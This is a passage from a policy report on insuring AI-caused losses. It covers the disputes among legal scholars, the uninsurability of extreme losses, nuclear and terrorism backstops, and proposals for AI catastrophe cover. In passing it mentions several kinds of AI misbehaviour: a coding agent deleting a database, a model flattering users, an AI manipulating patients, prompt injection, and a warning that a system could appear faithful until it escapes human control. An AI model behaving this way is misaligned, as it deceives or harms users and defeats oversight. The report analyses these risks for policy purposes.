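The first disagreement is about data. Schwarcz and Wolff argue that companies have little reason to publicise their AI failures, and that victims may never learn that AI was involved. Trout replies that every new risk lacks a claims history, and that insurers can test an AI system cheaply, which they couldn't do with the first nuclear power plants. This reply is strong for common errors but weaker for rare and costly failures, which a few thousand tests may never produce.

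Both sides think the speed of change is a serious problem. Schwarcz and Wolff note that AI often causes harm by accident, and accidents should be easier to predict than what a determined attacker will do. But they think AI is developing too fast for this to help much, except in narrow uses where the technology has been in place for some time. Trout is more hopeful that insurers can adapt if they keep testing, and points to continuous scanning in cyber insurance as a precedent. However, continuous scanning took many years to develop, and many businesses already use AI agents.

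The most important disagreement is about the effect of basing premiums on revenue and industry. Schwarcz and Wolff say such premiums lead companies to conclude that safety work isn't worth the money. Trout accepts that they don't reward care, but argues that they can still discourage companies from doing too much of a risky activity, because companies pay more as they grow.

A premium based only on sales could give an AI vendor little reason to make its product safer. If an insurer charges $1 for every $1,000 of sales, a vendor with $20 million in sales pays $20,000. Doubling its sales would add $20,000 to the premium, which would hardly deter a vendor that earns a 20% profit, or $4 million, on the extra sales. Spending $100,000 to halve the product's error rate would not reduce the premium. Trout is mainly concerned with frontier developers and very large losses, where premiums could be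 high enough to change what developers do. For ordinary vendors, Schwarcz and Wolff have the better argument, unless the insurer also makes cover depend on specific safeguards.

Trout does expect insurers to set such conditions. They could, for example, require protection against prompt injection, in which hidden instructions in a document or web page take control of an AI system. Schwarcz and Wolff doubt that insurers will know what to require, because experts agree on little beyond broad ideas such as audits and testing. This objection is weaker for AI agents with limited tasks. Insurers don't need years of claims data to know, for example, that blocking an agent from deleting databases makes data loss less likely.

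Both sides worry that insurers will spend money on lawyers instead of safety. Trout would reduce the temptation with disclosure laws and, for catastrophes, liability without fault. If victims don't have to prove carelessness, hiding evidence of it is less useful. Trout thinks clear liability has worked before. After US states made employers liable for workplace injuries in the 1910s, insurers sent inspectors and safety engineers into factories, and injury rates fell by half between 1926 and 1945. It is hard to know how much insurers contributed to that fall, because factories changed in many other ways.

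Trout also describes a less obvious problem with liability that depends on fault. Courts often judge a company by comparing it with the rest of its industry. If no vendor of hiring tools tests for age bias, a vendor that doesn't test may not seem careless. An insurer that covered most of these vendors would help the worst ones reach the usual standard, but it would have little reason to promote a stricter test, since every vendor that failed to adopt it would become easier to sue.

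The two sides also disagree about how much governments should rely on insurers. Schwarcz and Wolff want laws that require companies to report AI harms and carry out audits and tests. They blame misplaced hope in insurers for a long delay in cybersecurity regulation. The United States didn't pass a broad law on reporting attacks against critical infrastructure until 2022, ten years after the Homeland Security meeting. They admit that regulators will also struggle to choose the right safeguards. Trout acknowledges that private regulation could stop governments from building their own expertise.

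They agree on more than their articles' titles suggest. Both welcome California's 2025 law requiring large AI companies to report their risks and safeguards, and neither expects the insurance market to make AI safe without government action.

### Which conditions AI meets

Schwarcz and Wolff expect insurers to do well at reducing harm where accidents are frequent and visible, such as self-driving car crashes. Trout puts more weight on the law and the structure of the insurance market. Insurers put much more effort into preventing losses when they write a few large policies than many small ones, and industry insiders told Trout that policies above about $100 million get far more attention than smaller ones. Trout also argues that the best examples of insurers improving safety nearly all involve mutuals, which are owned by their policyholders and so have a direct reason to reduce everyone's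 losses.

| Condition | Who stresses it | Does AI meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Harm is frequent and visible | Schwarcz and Wolff | Yes for car crashes, but not for biased hiring tools and many agents' mistakes |
| Insurers can tell careful companies from careless ones | Both sides | Partly, since they can check an agent's permissions but can't easily measure rare failures |
| Experts know which safeguards work | Schwarcz and Wolff | For some simple controls on agents |
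| Liability is clear and strict | Trout | In the EU for injuries from defective new products, but less so in the United States |
| A few large policies hold most of the risk | Trout | No, since AI vendors mostly buy much smaller policies |
| The insurer specialises in the industry, or its policyholders own it | Trout | Partly, since specialists sell the policies but general insurers often pay the claims |
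| The insurer keeps the benefit of its safety work | Trout | No, since vendors can change insurers at renewal |

AI products used by ordinary businesses therefore meet only a few of these conditions, though some meet more than others. Insurers have the best chance of reducing harm from self-driving cars, and a reasonable chance with agents whose mistakes quickly cost their users money. They have a poor chance with hiring tools, because applicants rarely learn why they were rejected.

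An insurance requirement in a supply contract makes the vendor buy cover, but it doesn't create the other conditions needed for insurance to improve safety. Trout describes a badly designed law that would make many companies carry modest cover for a wide range of harms, including small and frequent ones, and let insurers add exclusions. Trout expects that insurers would compete for the new business, put limited effort into assessing each company and learn about the risk mostly from claims. Safety would improve little, if at all. A customer that asks only for a certificate showing $5 million of AI cover risks the same result.

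A customer can do better by asking for a safeguard that is easy to check, just as a fuel tank's age and material were easy to check. For the coding agent that deleted a database, that safeguard could be a block on deleting data without a person's approval. A hiring tool has no single feature that shows as plainly that it treats older applicants fairly, so the customer would have to rely on repeated tests.

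## Why extreme losses are largely uninsurable

An insurer that covers AI hiring tools and support agents can expect many small claims and a few large ones. But AI could contribute to far larger losses, such as a failed power grid, an engineered epidemic, or a faulty model that disrupts thousands of businesses in the same week. Most extreme AI losses are uninsurable in practice, which means that no insurer will cover them at a price buyers will pay. Some of the reasons apply equally to wars and epidemics.

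### Berliner's nine conditions

In 1982 Baruch Berliner listed the conditions a risk should meet before insurers can cover it. *AI Liability Insurance With an Example in AI-Powered E-diagnosis System* (2023) sets out nine of them and applies them to software that diagnoses patients. The table below applies the same nine to extreme AI losses.

| Condition | An insurable loss | An extreme AI loss |
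|---|---|---|
| Occurrence | Strikes policyholders independently | Could strike many users of one model at once |
| Largest possible loss | Stays within what the insurer can manage | Could exceed the insurer's entire capital |
| Average loss | Is moderate | Unknown, and may have no finite value |
| Exposure | Comes from a large enough pool of similar risks | Few companies train frontier models |
| Information | Is about as clear to the insurer as to the insured | Developers know far more than insurers |
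| Premium | Is affordable | Could be many times the expected loss |
| Limit | Is high enough for the buyer | Far below the possible loss |
| Public policy | Is one that society accepts insurance for | Disputed, since cover pays victims but may weaken care |
| Law | Is legal to insure | Usually met for accidents, but not for deliberate harm |

The diagnosis software did much better. The paper treats the software's errors as independent, which is reasonable if each mistake concerns one unusual patient, but less so if a bad update makes the software misread thousands of scans overnight.

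Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, reduce the list to six conditions and find that hallucination meets all of them. A failure at a company that supplies models to many other companies meets only two in full and fails three, because the losses aren't independent, they have no clear upper bound, and the premium would be too high. Leung and colleagues compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions and found no product that covers such losses as they build up across insurers. They used public descriptions, so a privately negotiated contract could be an exception.

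Correlation, heavy tails, unknown probabilities and limited capital explain most of these failures. These obstacles often occur together, but removing one leaves the others in place. For example, better tests might show how often a model fails, but they would not reduce the number of vendors that depend on it.

### How correlation defeats pooling

Insurance works because the total losses of a large group are steadier than the losses of any one member. Consider an insurer with 10,000 policies, each with a 1% chance of a $1 million loss in a year. It expects 100 losses, or $100 million. The standard deviation measures how far the actual total usually strays from that figure. It is the square root of the variance, which is:

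Variance of the total = n × σ² × [1 + (n − 1) × ρ]

Here n is the number of policies, σ is the standard deviation of the loss on a single policy (about $99,500 in this case), and ρ is the correlation between losses on any two policies. The correlation is zero if a loss on one policy doesn't change the chance of a loss on the other, and one if the two always have losses together.

With no correlation, the standard deviation of the total is about $10 million, so the insurer will pay between $80 million and $120 million in roughly 19 years out of 20. With a correlation of 0.1, the bracketed term in the formula rises from 1 to about 1,001, and the standard deviation rises to about $315 million, while the expected loss stays at $100 million.

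| Policies | Expected loss | Standard deviation, no correlation | Standard deviation, correlation of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $1 million | $1 million | $3.3 million |
| 10,000 | $100 million | $10 million | $315 million |
| 1 million | $10 billion | $100 million | $31.5 billion |

As the insurer sells more policies, the relative risk in the third column falls steadily from 100% of the expected loss to 1%. In the last column, the relative risk stays at about three times the expected loss no matter how many policies the insurer sells.

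When policies depend on a shared model, even a correlation of 0.1 could mean a rare but very large loss. In 99 years out of 100, the 10,000 policies might lead to about 68 claims, or $68 million. In the remaining year, a fault in the model would cause claims on almost a third of the policies, at a cost of $3.2 billion. If the insurer charged $150 million a year, it would keep about $80 million in each ordinary year, before expenses. It would have an 82% chance of twenty such years in a row, and its managers could easily conclude that the business was safe.

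Three model providers dominate the market, so insurers have little room to spread this risk. If the insurer divided its policies equally among three developers with unrelated faults, the standard deviation would fall from $315 million to about $182 million. With ten developers it would be about $100 million, still ten times the figure for independent losses.

Trout and colleagues point out two things that reduce this risk. Each provider runs several families of models, which tend to fail in different ways, and most companies that build AI products keep a backup model from another provider. A backup helps in an outage, but it may never switch on if the main model behaves badly while still running. In 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o to be more agreeable, then reversed the change a week later because many users found that it flattered them and reinforced delusions. A similar fault in a model that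 gives financial advice could cause every product built on it to give bad advice for a week.

Policies can also be correlated when their vendors use different models. Trout and colleagues list several shared causes:

- Three cloud companies provide about 60% of the computing services that AI agents run on.
- A flaw in a popular tool for building agents can affect everyone who uses it. Researchers found one that exposed customer data through all agents built on Salesforce's Agentforce.
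- Some attacks work on many models, and a malicious instruction could spread from one agent to the next.
- Agents from different companies may react to each other in ways that nobody planned, as trading programs have done in sudden market crashes.
- A court ruling can make a whole industry liable at once.

The last of these can happen without a technical fault. If higher courts accept Derek Mobley's argument that a vendor can be an employer's agent, claims could rise against every company that sells hiring tools, whichever model it uses. Trout and colleagues say that unexpected changes in legal doctrine helped bring US liability insurance close to collapse in the 1980s.

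Aon's Kevin Kalinich has said that insurers could absorb a very large loss at one company. According to Leung and colleagues, who cite his remarks to the Financial Times, insurers can't, however, readily price a mistake by an AI provider that creates "a systemic, correlated, aggregated risk".

### Losses with no finite average

In the example every loss cost $1 million, but real losses vary, and for some risks a few enormous ones make up most of the total. Statisticians say that such risks have heavy tails. They often describe them with a Pareto distribution, in which the chance that a loss is larger than x is:

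(m ÷ x)^α

The smallest possible loss is m, and α determines how quickly larger losses become rarer. The average loss is α × m ÷ (α − 1) if α is greater than 1, and infinite if α is 1 or less.

This is easiest to see when α is exactly 1 and the smallest loss is $1 million. A loss above $100 million is then a tenth as likely as one above $10 million, but ten times as costly. Losses between $1 million and $10 million contribute $2.3 million to the average, and so does each tenfold range above that, so the sum grows without limit. If an insurer averaged its past claims, occasional record losses would keep pushing the average up, and it would never settle.

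| α | Average loss | Chance that a loss is above $100 million |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | $2 million | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1.5 | $3 million | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 | No finite average | 1 in 100 |
| 0.5 | No finite average | 1 in 10 |

A policy limit makes the insurer's average payout finite again. With α at 1, the expected payout per loss is $3.3 million under a $10 million limit and $7.9 million under a $1 billion limit. Low limits therefore let insurers cover a heavy-tailed risk, but they leave the worst losses to the insured and the victims. Real losses also have an upper bound, because there is a finite amount to destroy, but that bound is too high to be much use to an insurer.

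Nobody knows whether AI losses follow a Pareto distribution or, if they do, what the value of α is. Trout and colleagues say only that losses from AI agents could become heavy-tailed if the industry does little to control the worst cases. They see signs of this in the growing cost of the most serious incidents, from a chatbot's invented refund policy in 2022 to lawsuits over deaths in 2025.

When tails are heavy enough, sharing risks also makes an insurer more likely to bear an extreme loss. Suppose an insurer swaps half of one risk for half of another, independent one. It then bears more than $100 million mainly if one of the two losses exceeds $200 million. With α at 2, the swap halves the chance of that, to about 1 in 20,000. With α at 0.5, the swap raises the chance from 10% to about 14%, because losses twice as large are not much rarer and the insurer is exposed to two risks instead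 of one.

Ibragimov, Jaffee and Walden use this effect in *Nondiversification traps in catastrophe insurance markets* to explain why insurers may refuse to cover catastrophes even when the market as a whole has enough money. In their model, insurers face heavy-tailed losses but can lose no more than their own capital. Sharing a risk among many insurers would make them all safer, but sharing it among a few can make each of them worse off, so no insurer wants to start unless enough others take part.

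In a simpler example of how such a trap can arise, each insurer has $100 million of capital and covers one risk with a 1% chance of a $500 million loss. The insurers agree to share all losses equally, and the example leaves out premiums.

| Insurers that share | Chance that they all fail in a year |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 2 | 2% |
| 4 | 3.9% |
| 5 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 0.01% |

If two to four insurers pool their risks, a single $500 million loss still bankrupts all of them, and pooling exposes each insurer to more risks that could cause such a loss. Five insurers can together survive one loss of that size, so they fail only if two happen in the same year. Each insurer gains from pooling only if at least four others join. Ibragimov and colleagues therefore see a possible role for a central agency that coordinates insurers.

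Insurers can cover extreme losses only if they can spread the risk across enough independent catastrophes. They can pool earthquake risk in Japan with hurricane risk in Florida because neither disaster makes the other more likely. Extreme AI losses may not be independent enough to pool this way if most of them would come from three developers' models.

### Probabilities that nobody can check

The examples so far assume that the insurer knows the odds. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, argues that neither the probability nor the severity of AI harms can be determined. Economists call this Knightian uncertainty, to distinguish it from risks with known odds, such as a bet on roulette. Natural disasters pose a milder version of the problem. Kunreuther (1998), in *Paying the Price*, considers how to decide whether a risk is insurable and what to charge for "ambiguous risks with catastrophic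 potential".

For a $20 billion AI disaster, the answer depends almost entirely on a number that insurers can't observe:

| Yearly chance | Expected cost per year | Chance of ten years without a disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | $2 million | 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | $20 million | 99% |
| 1 in 100 | $200 million | 90% |

The expected cost varies a hundredfold across the rows, but a decade without an extreme loss is likely in every row, so it would provide little evidence about which row is right. An insurer would need about 3,000 years without such a loss to be 95% confident that the annual chance was below 1 in 1,000. Seismologists can look for traces of old earthquakes, but an AI insurer would be collecting evidence about models that developers replace within months.

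Uncertainty about the odds also creates correlation, even when the policies are otherwise independent. Suppose the insurer with 10,000 policies can't tell whether the yearly chance of a loss is 0.5% or 1.5%. It expects $100 million of losses on average, but the true average is either $50 million or $150 million. The standard deviation is now about $50 million instead of $10 million, because a wrong estimate is wrong for every policy at once.

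An insurer can still set a price by studying how a system might fail, instead of waiting for failures. Nuclear insurers estimated accident rates fairly well in the 1970s with very little data. But reactors changed slowly, and insurers' engineers could inspect them. For AI, the chance of disaster also depends on who gets access to a model and what they try to do with it, so insurers can't determine it by inspecting the model alone.

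### The price of keeping $20 billion ready

Even an insurer that knew the odds of an extreme loss would need enough money to pay for it. A $20 billion loss with a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000 has an expected cost of $20 million a year. But it could happen in the first year, so an insurer that wants to be certain of paying has to keep $20 billion available from the start. If investors want an 8% return on that capital, it costs the insurer $1.6 billion a year, eighty times the expected loss.

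The insurer can invest the money in safe bonds, and if those yield 4%, the premium has to supply only the other $800 million of the investors' return. That is still forty times the expected loss, and few companies would pay it for cover they will almost certainly never use.

Cover is most expensive when all the capital backs a single risk. A large insurer uses the same capital to back many risks, since those risks are unlikely to produce claims in the same year. The next table shows what happens when several independent risks, each a 1 in 1,000 chance of a $20 billion loss, share the same $20 billion of capital at an 8% return.

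| Risks that share the capital | Yearly cost of capital per risk | Chance in a year that claims exceed the capital |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1.6 billion | None |
| 20 | $80 million | About 1 in 5,300 |
| 100 | $16 million | About 1 in 200 |

With twenty risks, a premium of about $100 million would cover the expected loss and the capital. This is the main reason to think private insurers could do more. A reinsurer that already covers hurricanes and earthquakes might need little extra capital to cover one AI disaster as well, if it is unrelated to them.

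The saving disappears if the risks share a cause. If all twenty policies depended on the same model, one fault could produce $400 billion of claims against $20 billion of capital. An AI disaster could also reduce the value of the investments that insurers rely on to pay claims. According to Trout and colleagues, the leading AI-related companies have accounted for about three quarters of returns since ChatGPT's launch on the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. If a disaster destroyed confidence in AI, even insurers with no AI policies would lose money on the shares they own.

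The cost of cover also depends on the kind of insurer. In *Equilibrium with Monoline and Multiline Structures*, Ibragimov, Walden and Jaffee model a market in which holding capital is costly. They conclude that insurers covering many kinds of risk will serve markets with a large number of essentially independent risks, while specialists will serve those where the risks are few, unequal or correlated. Extreme AI losses belong to the second group. A specialist's capital supports few unrelated risks, so its costs will be closer to those in the first row of the table than to those in the last.

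A shortage of capital can limit insurance even where the odds are better known, as with natural catastrophes. *The market for catastrophe risk* finds that most insurers buy relatively little reinsurance for the largest events, although theory suggests that this protection is the most valuable. Premiums are also high compared with expected losses. Of eight possible explanations, the paper considers a restricted supply of capital the most convincing.

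### How much insurers could pay

Trout, whose employer sells AI insurance, estimates that the largest property and liability policies pay out a few billion dollars at most. Airlines and nuclear operators buy policies of this size. Some companies combine several policies, but Trout doubts that any company has more than $20 billion of cover and treats $20 billion as the limit of commercial insurance.

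US property and casualty insurers had about $1.1 trillion of surplus (assets minus liabilities) in 2023. A $20 billion claim would use less than 2% of it, but the same surplus also backs the country's home, car and business insurance. Trout very roughly estimates the combined limits of all these policies at $30 trillion to $45 trillion, or about $27 to $41 of cover for each dollar of surplus. Insurers can promise this much only because they don't expect to have to pay out on every policy at once.

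Trout and colleagues expect private insurers to offer limited cover for AI catastrophes that cost less than $50 billion and almost none for larger ones. Their example of the smaller kind is the 2024 CrowdStrike outage, in which a faulty software update disabled computers around the world and cost the United States tens of billions of dollars. US health-related losses from COVID-19 exceeded $10 trillion, about nine times the insurers' surplus. Whatever its legal purpose, Anthropic's warning to investors that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a severe incident is therefore plausible.

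Existing AI insurance policies are far too small for extreme losses. Even a $50 million limit would cover only 0.25% of a $20 billion loss.

### War, nuclear and infrastructure exclusions

A higher limit is no help if the policy excludes the cause of the loss. Trout considers it all but certain that existing policies exclude three kinds of catastrophe:

- war-like acts
- nuclear or radiological harm
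- the failure of critical infrastructure, such as the power grid

All three can cause losses for many policyholders at once, and AI could contribute to any of them. In November 2025, Anthropic reportedly caught attackers backed by the Chinese state using its model Claude against dozens of targets. The model carried out 80% to 90% of the tactical work without human help. If similar attackers shut down a power grid, insurers could invoke both the war and infrastructure exclusions. They might have trouble proving that a state was behind the attack, but the infrastructure exclusion may not require such proof.

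A customer that buys AI for a power company, a hospital or a port should therefore look for these exclusions as well as the newer AI ones. A supply contract can require the vendor to disclose them but can't realistically require their removal, because few insurers would agree to that at any price the vendor could afford.

### Who gains from preventing a $1 billion loss

Low insurance limits affect prevention as well as compensation. If a vendor with $50 million of assets and $10 million of liability insurance sells a product that causes a $1 billion loss, the vendor and its insurer can pay at most $60 million, or 6% of the loss, and the victims bear the other $940 million.

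Now suppose that a safeguard costing $1 million a year would reduce the yearly chance of this loss from 1% to 0.5%.

| Who bears the loss | Amount | Yearly saving from the safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor | $50 million | $250,000 |
| Insurer | $10 million | $50,000 |
| Victims | $940 million | $4.7 million |

The safeguard saves $5 million a year on average, five times its cost. But the vendor and the insurer save only $300,000 of that, so neither has a financial reason to pay for it, even if they split the bill. Good underwriting doesn't solve this problem, because even an insurer that understood the danger perfectly would have only $10 million at stake.

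With $150 million of cover, the vendor and the insurer would save $1 million a year between them, just enough to pay for the safeguard. A customer is unlikely to demand that much cover, because most of the extra payout would go to strangers.

The same calculation applies to frontier developers at a larger scale. Even with Anthropic's $131 billion and another $20 billion of insurance, a developer could pay only about 15% of a $1 trillion loss. Trout thinks the largest technology companies could pay for losses around $20 billion, and that at that scale competition distorts developers' decisions more than a lack of assets does. Trout expects that neither Sam Altman nor Elon Musk would behave very differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents.

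### Why no payment can compensate for extinction

Some experts think that advanced AI could cause human extinction. Insurance could not compensate anyone for that outcome, because nobody would be left to receive the money, bring a claim or enforce a judgment. An insurer that sold extinction cover would never have to pay a claim, so it could profit from a premium of one dollar. That premium would not reflect the risk or give the developer a reason to reduce it.

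Gabriel Weil explains in *Your AI Breaks It?* that liability fails well before that point. A catastrophe might disrupt society so badly that courts stop working. Even if they kept working, a disaster that killed a million people would bankrupt the company responsible and exhaust any plausible insurance policy. At $5 million a death, damages would come to $5 trillion, more than four times the entire surplus of US property and casualty insurers.

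Weil proposes to charge companies for these risks earlier, through punitive damages after near misses. Suppose an AI system manipulates patients into joining a drug trial, and some suffer serious side effects. Ordinary damages would compensate those patients. A court could add punitive damages because the same tendency to deceive might have led to a catastrophe in a more capable system.

Punitive damages for near misses work better when there are more near misses for each catastrophe. Suppose a company and its insurers can pay at most $20 billion for one incident, and the catastrophe would cost $20 trillion. If there are 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, the damages for each must be $20 billion, the most they can pay. If there are only 10, the damages for each must be $2 trillion, far more than they can pay. Weil accepts that punitive damages are unlikely to prevent the most extreme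 risks when near misses are this rare. Courts would also have to estimate how much harm a disaster that never happened would have caused.

### Whether insuring smaller disasters would help

Trout argues that insurance could reduce the risk of extinction without covering it. If the causes of smaller catastrophes also make extinction more likely, a company that prevents those catastrophes will help to prevent extinction too. An insurer with $20 billion at stake in a loss-of-control accident might insist that a developer isolate its agents during tests, limit their access to the internet and have a reliable way to shut them down. These measures would also be useful in a worse accident.

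The insurer would still choose its precautions according to what it might have to pay. Suppose a measure would prevent both a $20 billion disaster with a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000 and a $100 trillion disaster with a yearly chance of 1 in 100,000. It would save $20 million a year in expected insured losses and $1 billion a year in expected uninsured losses. If the measure cost $10 million a year, the insurer would pay for it, and the rest of the world would benefit for free. If it cost $50 million a year, the insurer would refuse, even though the measure would prevent about twenty times that much in expected losses.

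The argument is more persuasive for some dangers than for others. Poor security around a powerful model could lead to a costly theft this year and something much worse later, and better security would help prevent both. But many safeguards that prevent ordinary claims do little about extreme risks. A filter that stops an AI support agent from inventing refund policies won't keep someone from using a model to design a virus. If insurers mainly reward that kind of safeguard, developers could spend more on safety without reducing the largest dangers much.

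Insurers also learn about risk mostly from accidents and tests, which could both mislead them about the most dangerous systems. Weil warns that an AI system aware of its situation might appear to serve its users faithfully until it had a chance to escape human control. Such a system could have an excellent claims record, and an insurer that based its price on that record would give the developer a discount.

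## Arranging cover for losses that private insurers refuse

Insurers have refused very large risks before. In the 1950s they would not sell enough cover for a nuclear meltdown, and after the attacks of 11 September 2001 many stopped covering terrorism. In both cases the US government set up a scheme that combined private insurers' money with money from other sources. Most proposals for covering AI catastrophes borrow from one of these schemes.

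### How the United States insures nuclear accidents

When the US government opened nuclear power to private companies, most utilities stayed away because they couldn't buy affordable insurance. Congress responded in 1957 with the Price-Anderson Act, which makes plant operators show that they can compensate the public but limits what they can owe. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* gives the current amounts. After an accident, the money would come from these sources in turn:

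1. The insurers' pool. Each plant site carries $500 million of liability cover from American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of US insurers and reinsurers that has no competitor for this cover. A site with one reactor paid about $1.1 million for it in 2025.
2. The other operators. If the damage exceeds $500 million, every operator in the country owes an equal share of the excess for each of its reactors, up to about $158 million per reactor. With 95 reactors taking part, this can raise about $15 billion.
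3. A surcharge. If a court finds that claims may exceed even that amount, operators owe up to 5% more, or about $7.9 million per reactor.
4. Congress. Operators owe nothing further, and Congress has to decide whether to provide more.

The law doesn't say where Congress would find the money, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025).

Operators pay their share of the $15 billion only after an accident, so these are known as retrospective payments, or "deferred premium charges" in the federal rule (eCFR). An operator pays at most $24.7 million per reactor in a year, which protects it from bankruptcy but slows compensation.

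| Damage to the public | Insurers' pool pays | Reactor operators pay | Left for Congress |
|---|---|---|---|
| $400 million | $400 million | Nothing | Nothing |
| $10 billion | $500 million | $9.5 billion ($100 million per reactor) | Nothing |
| $20 billion | $500 million | $15.8 billion ($166 million per reactor) | $3.7 billion |

After a $10 billion accident, the last payments would arrive in the fifth year. A company with ten reactors would owe $1 billion even if the accident happened at a competitor's plant, so it has good reason to care how its competitors run their plants.

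No accident has yet cost more than the insurers' pool could pay, so the retrospective payments remain untested. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 cost the pool about $71 million, roughly half of what was then available. Insurance adjusters gave evacuated families money for living expenses, and the pool later reimbursed more than 600 people and families for lost wages.

Nuclear operators need separate cover for damage to the plant itself. After the Three Mile Island accident, the regulator began to require them to carry insurance for cleaning up the site, and the minimum is now $1.06 billion. Only Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual that the operators own, sells this insurance.

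### What the nuclear insurers' inspections achieved

American Nuclear Insurers employs nuclear engineers who inspect plants regularly. They give each site an Engineering Rating Factor, which can add a surcharge to its premium. Trout reports that these ratings correlate with the regulator's reports and with a safety index from the industry's self-regulatory body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). This suggests that the insurers can tell safer plants from less safe ones.

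NEIL probably influences its members more by requiring them to join INPO than through the surcharge, since even doubling a $1.1 million premium would cost a utility little. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) describes a case in which INPO told a utility's board and the federal regulator about warnings that managers had ignored. The utility's chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs.

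The insurers also estimated the danger well. A 1981 study inferred from their premiums that they expected serious core damage about once every 400 reactor-years (one reactor running for one year). The latest government-commissioned report at the time put the figure at once every 20,000. A country with 100 reactors would therefore expect an accident every four years by the insurers' estimate and every 200 years by the report's. A 1992 study of actual events found the insurers' estimate more accurate.

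Trout takes this as evidence that insurers can price a rare danger with very little data. But a premium also has to cover expenses, profit and an allowance for uncertainty, so the underwriters may have expected fewer accidents than the study inferred. They may have come closer to the truth because they were cautious, rather than because they understood reactors better.

Serious safety incidents at US plants have since become less than a tenth as common, which Trout says is "in no small part thanks to insurers". It is hard to tell how much insurers contributed, because federal inspectors, INPO and better engineering all affected the same plants over the same years, and there were no uninsured reactors to compare them with. The pool's maximum cover has also barely grown since 1957 after inflation, so insurers stood to lose little from a meltdown compared with the damage it could do. Insurance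 probably helped, especially through NEIL's link to INPO, but it worked alongside strict federal regulation that AI developers don't face.

### Terrorism cover after 2001

Before September 2001, US insurers usually included terrorism in commercial policies at no extra cost. The attacks cost them $32.5 billion. Insurers and reinsurers quickly excluded terrorism or charged far more to cover it. Trout notes that the price per dollar of cover at Chicago's O'Hare Airport rose more than 275-fold. Bank loans often required insurance that borrowers could no longer buy. Some airlines had to ground their planes, and work on major buildings stopped.

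Trout and colleagues put the total cost of the attacks at about $150 billion in 2026 dollars, including $56 billion for lives and property lost. They attribute most of the rest to public fear, and think the sudden loss of insurance made it worse. An AI disaster could have a similar effect if insurers responded by excluding AI everywhere at once. Vendors would then break the insurance clauses in their contracts through no fault of their own, and cautious customers would stop using products that still worked.

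Congress created a government backstop in the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002. Insurers must offer terrorism cover to businesses, which may decline it. Under the 2019 renewal, which set terms until the end of 2027, the government shares losses from an officially certified attack once they exceed $200 million across the industry. Each insurer first pays a deductible equal to 20% of its previous year's premiums for the relevant kinds of insurance. The government pays 80% of the remaining claims and the insurer pays 20%. Neither pays for losses above $100 billion in a year.

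For example, an insurer with $1 billion of premiums and $1.2 billion of claims would pay a $200 million deductible and $200 million of the remaining $1 billion. The government would pay the other $800 million.

The government charges insurers nothing in advance for this promise, though it can recover some of the money later through surcharges on business policies. Trout and colleagues call the programme "a straight subsidy" and cite evidence that it has led to moral hazard. The nuclear scheme, by contrast, has earned the government a modest profit.

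### Six proposals for AI

Researchers have proposed several ways to pay for AI catastrophes or make developers work harder to prevent them. None of the six below has been tried for frontier AI.

| Proposal | Who would pay | Closest precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Industry mutual | Frontier developers, through premiums | NEIL |
| Shared residual liability | The other developers, after a disaster | State funds that pay the claims of failed insurers |
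| Catastrophe bonds | Investors | Bonds that cover hurricanes and earthquakes |
| Government backstop | Taxpayers, above a set amount | The nuclear and terrorism schemes |
| Narrow insurance mandate | An independent insurer | Compulsory cover for nuclear plants |
| Damages for near misses | The developer, before any catastrophe | Ordinary punitive damages |

### A mutual of frontier developers

In a mutual, frontier developers would insure each other and pay premiums based on how risky their work is and how much of it they do. Trout expects a mutual to spread good practice and to fund safety research that no member would pay for alone. It could also borrow engineers from its members, which would help it avoid the shortage of expertise that ordinary insurers face.

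A mutual of AI developers may have too few members to spread the risk. The nuclear scheme divides $15 billion among 95 reactors. To match that, five AI developers would have to promise $3 billion each, and if the one that caused the disaster went bankrupt, the other four would owe $3.75 billion each. Trout accepts that pooling does little for such rare and severe losses and expects the benefit to come from members' scrutiny of each other. But that scrutiny may also be weaker in a small group. A mutual that gets 40% of its premiums from one developer would be reluctant to expel it, and members may be lenient with a competitor that will judge them next.

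The mutual could also help its members collude. Companies that meet to compare safety plans could agree on prices, or set entry conditions that a new competitor can't satisfy. The US McCarran-Ferguson Act exempts insurers from much of federal antitrust law but not from the ban on boycotts. Trout says the mutual therefore couldn't arbitrarily exclude a developer. The exemption is for the business of insurance, so it might not cover members that agreed on when to release their models.

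A related proposal, shared residual liability (Oxford Law Blogs, 2025), would make frontier developers jointly liable for any damages that one of them couldn't pay after a catastrophe. This would give them a reason to monitor each other, and nobody would need to set up an insurer. But a careful developer might have to pay for a reckless competitor whose models it had no right to inspect. The law would have to give developers that right, which would again raise concerns about collusion.

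### Catastrophe bonds

A catastrophe bond pays for a disaster with investors' money. For example, investors might place $500 million in a trust for three years. The developer or its insurer would pay them 10% a year, or $50 million, on top of the interest the trust earns. If a specified AI catastrophe happened, the trust would pay claims and the investors would lose some or all of their money, but otherwise they would get it back.

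Capital markets have far more money than insurers, and the trust can't go bankrupt before it pays. But setting aside the full amount is expensive, and according to Trout and colleagues, such bonds provide only about 0.5% of cyber cover.

Supporters also hope that bond prices would show how likely investors think an AI catastrophe is. Trout and colleagues doubt this would work well, because developers know much more about their models than investors do, and somebody would still have to assess the risk before selling the bond. The event that triggers payment would also be hard to define. A hurricane bond can pay out when the wind reaches a set speed, but there is no comparable measurement for losing control of an AI system.

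### A government backstop

CSIS proposes that Congress prepare a backstop like the nuclear one and introduce it in stages. In a similar plan by Trout and colleagues, private insurers pay first, the AI industry pays next and the government pays the rest. The government would charge premiums and require security measures in return. It could also give insurers summary results from classified tests, such as tests of whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon.

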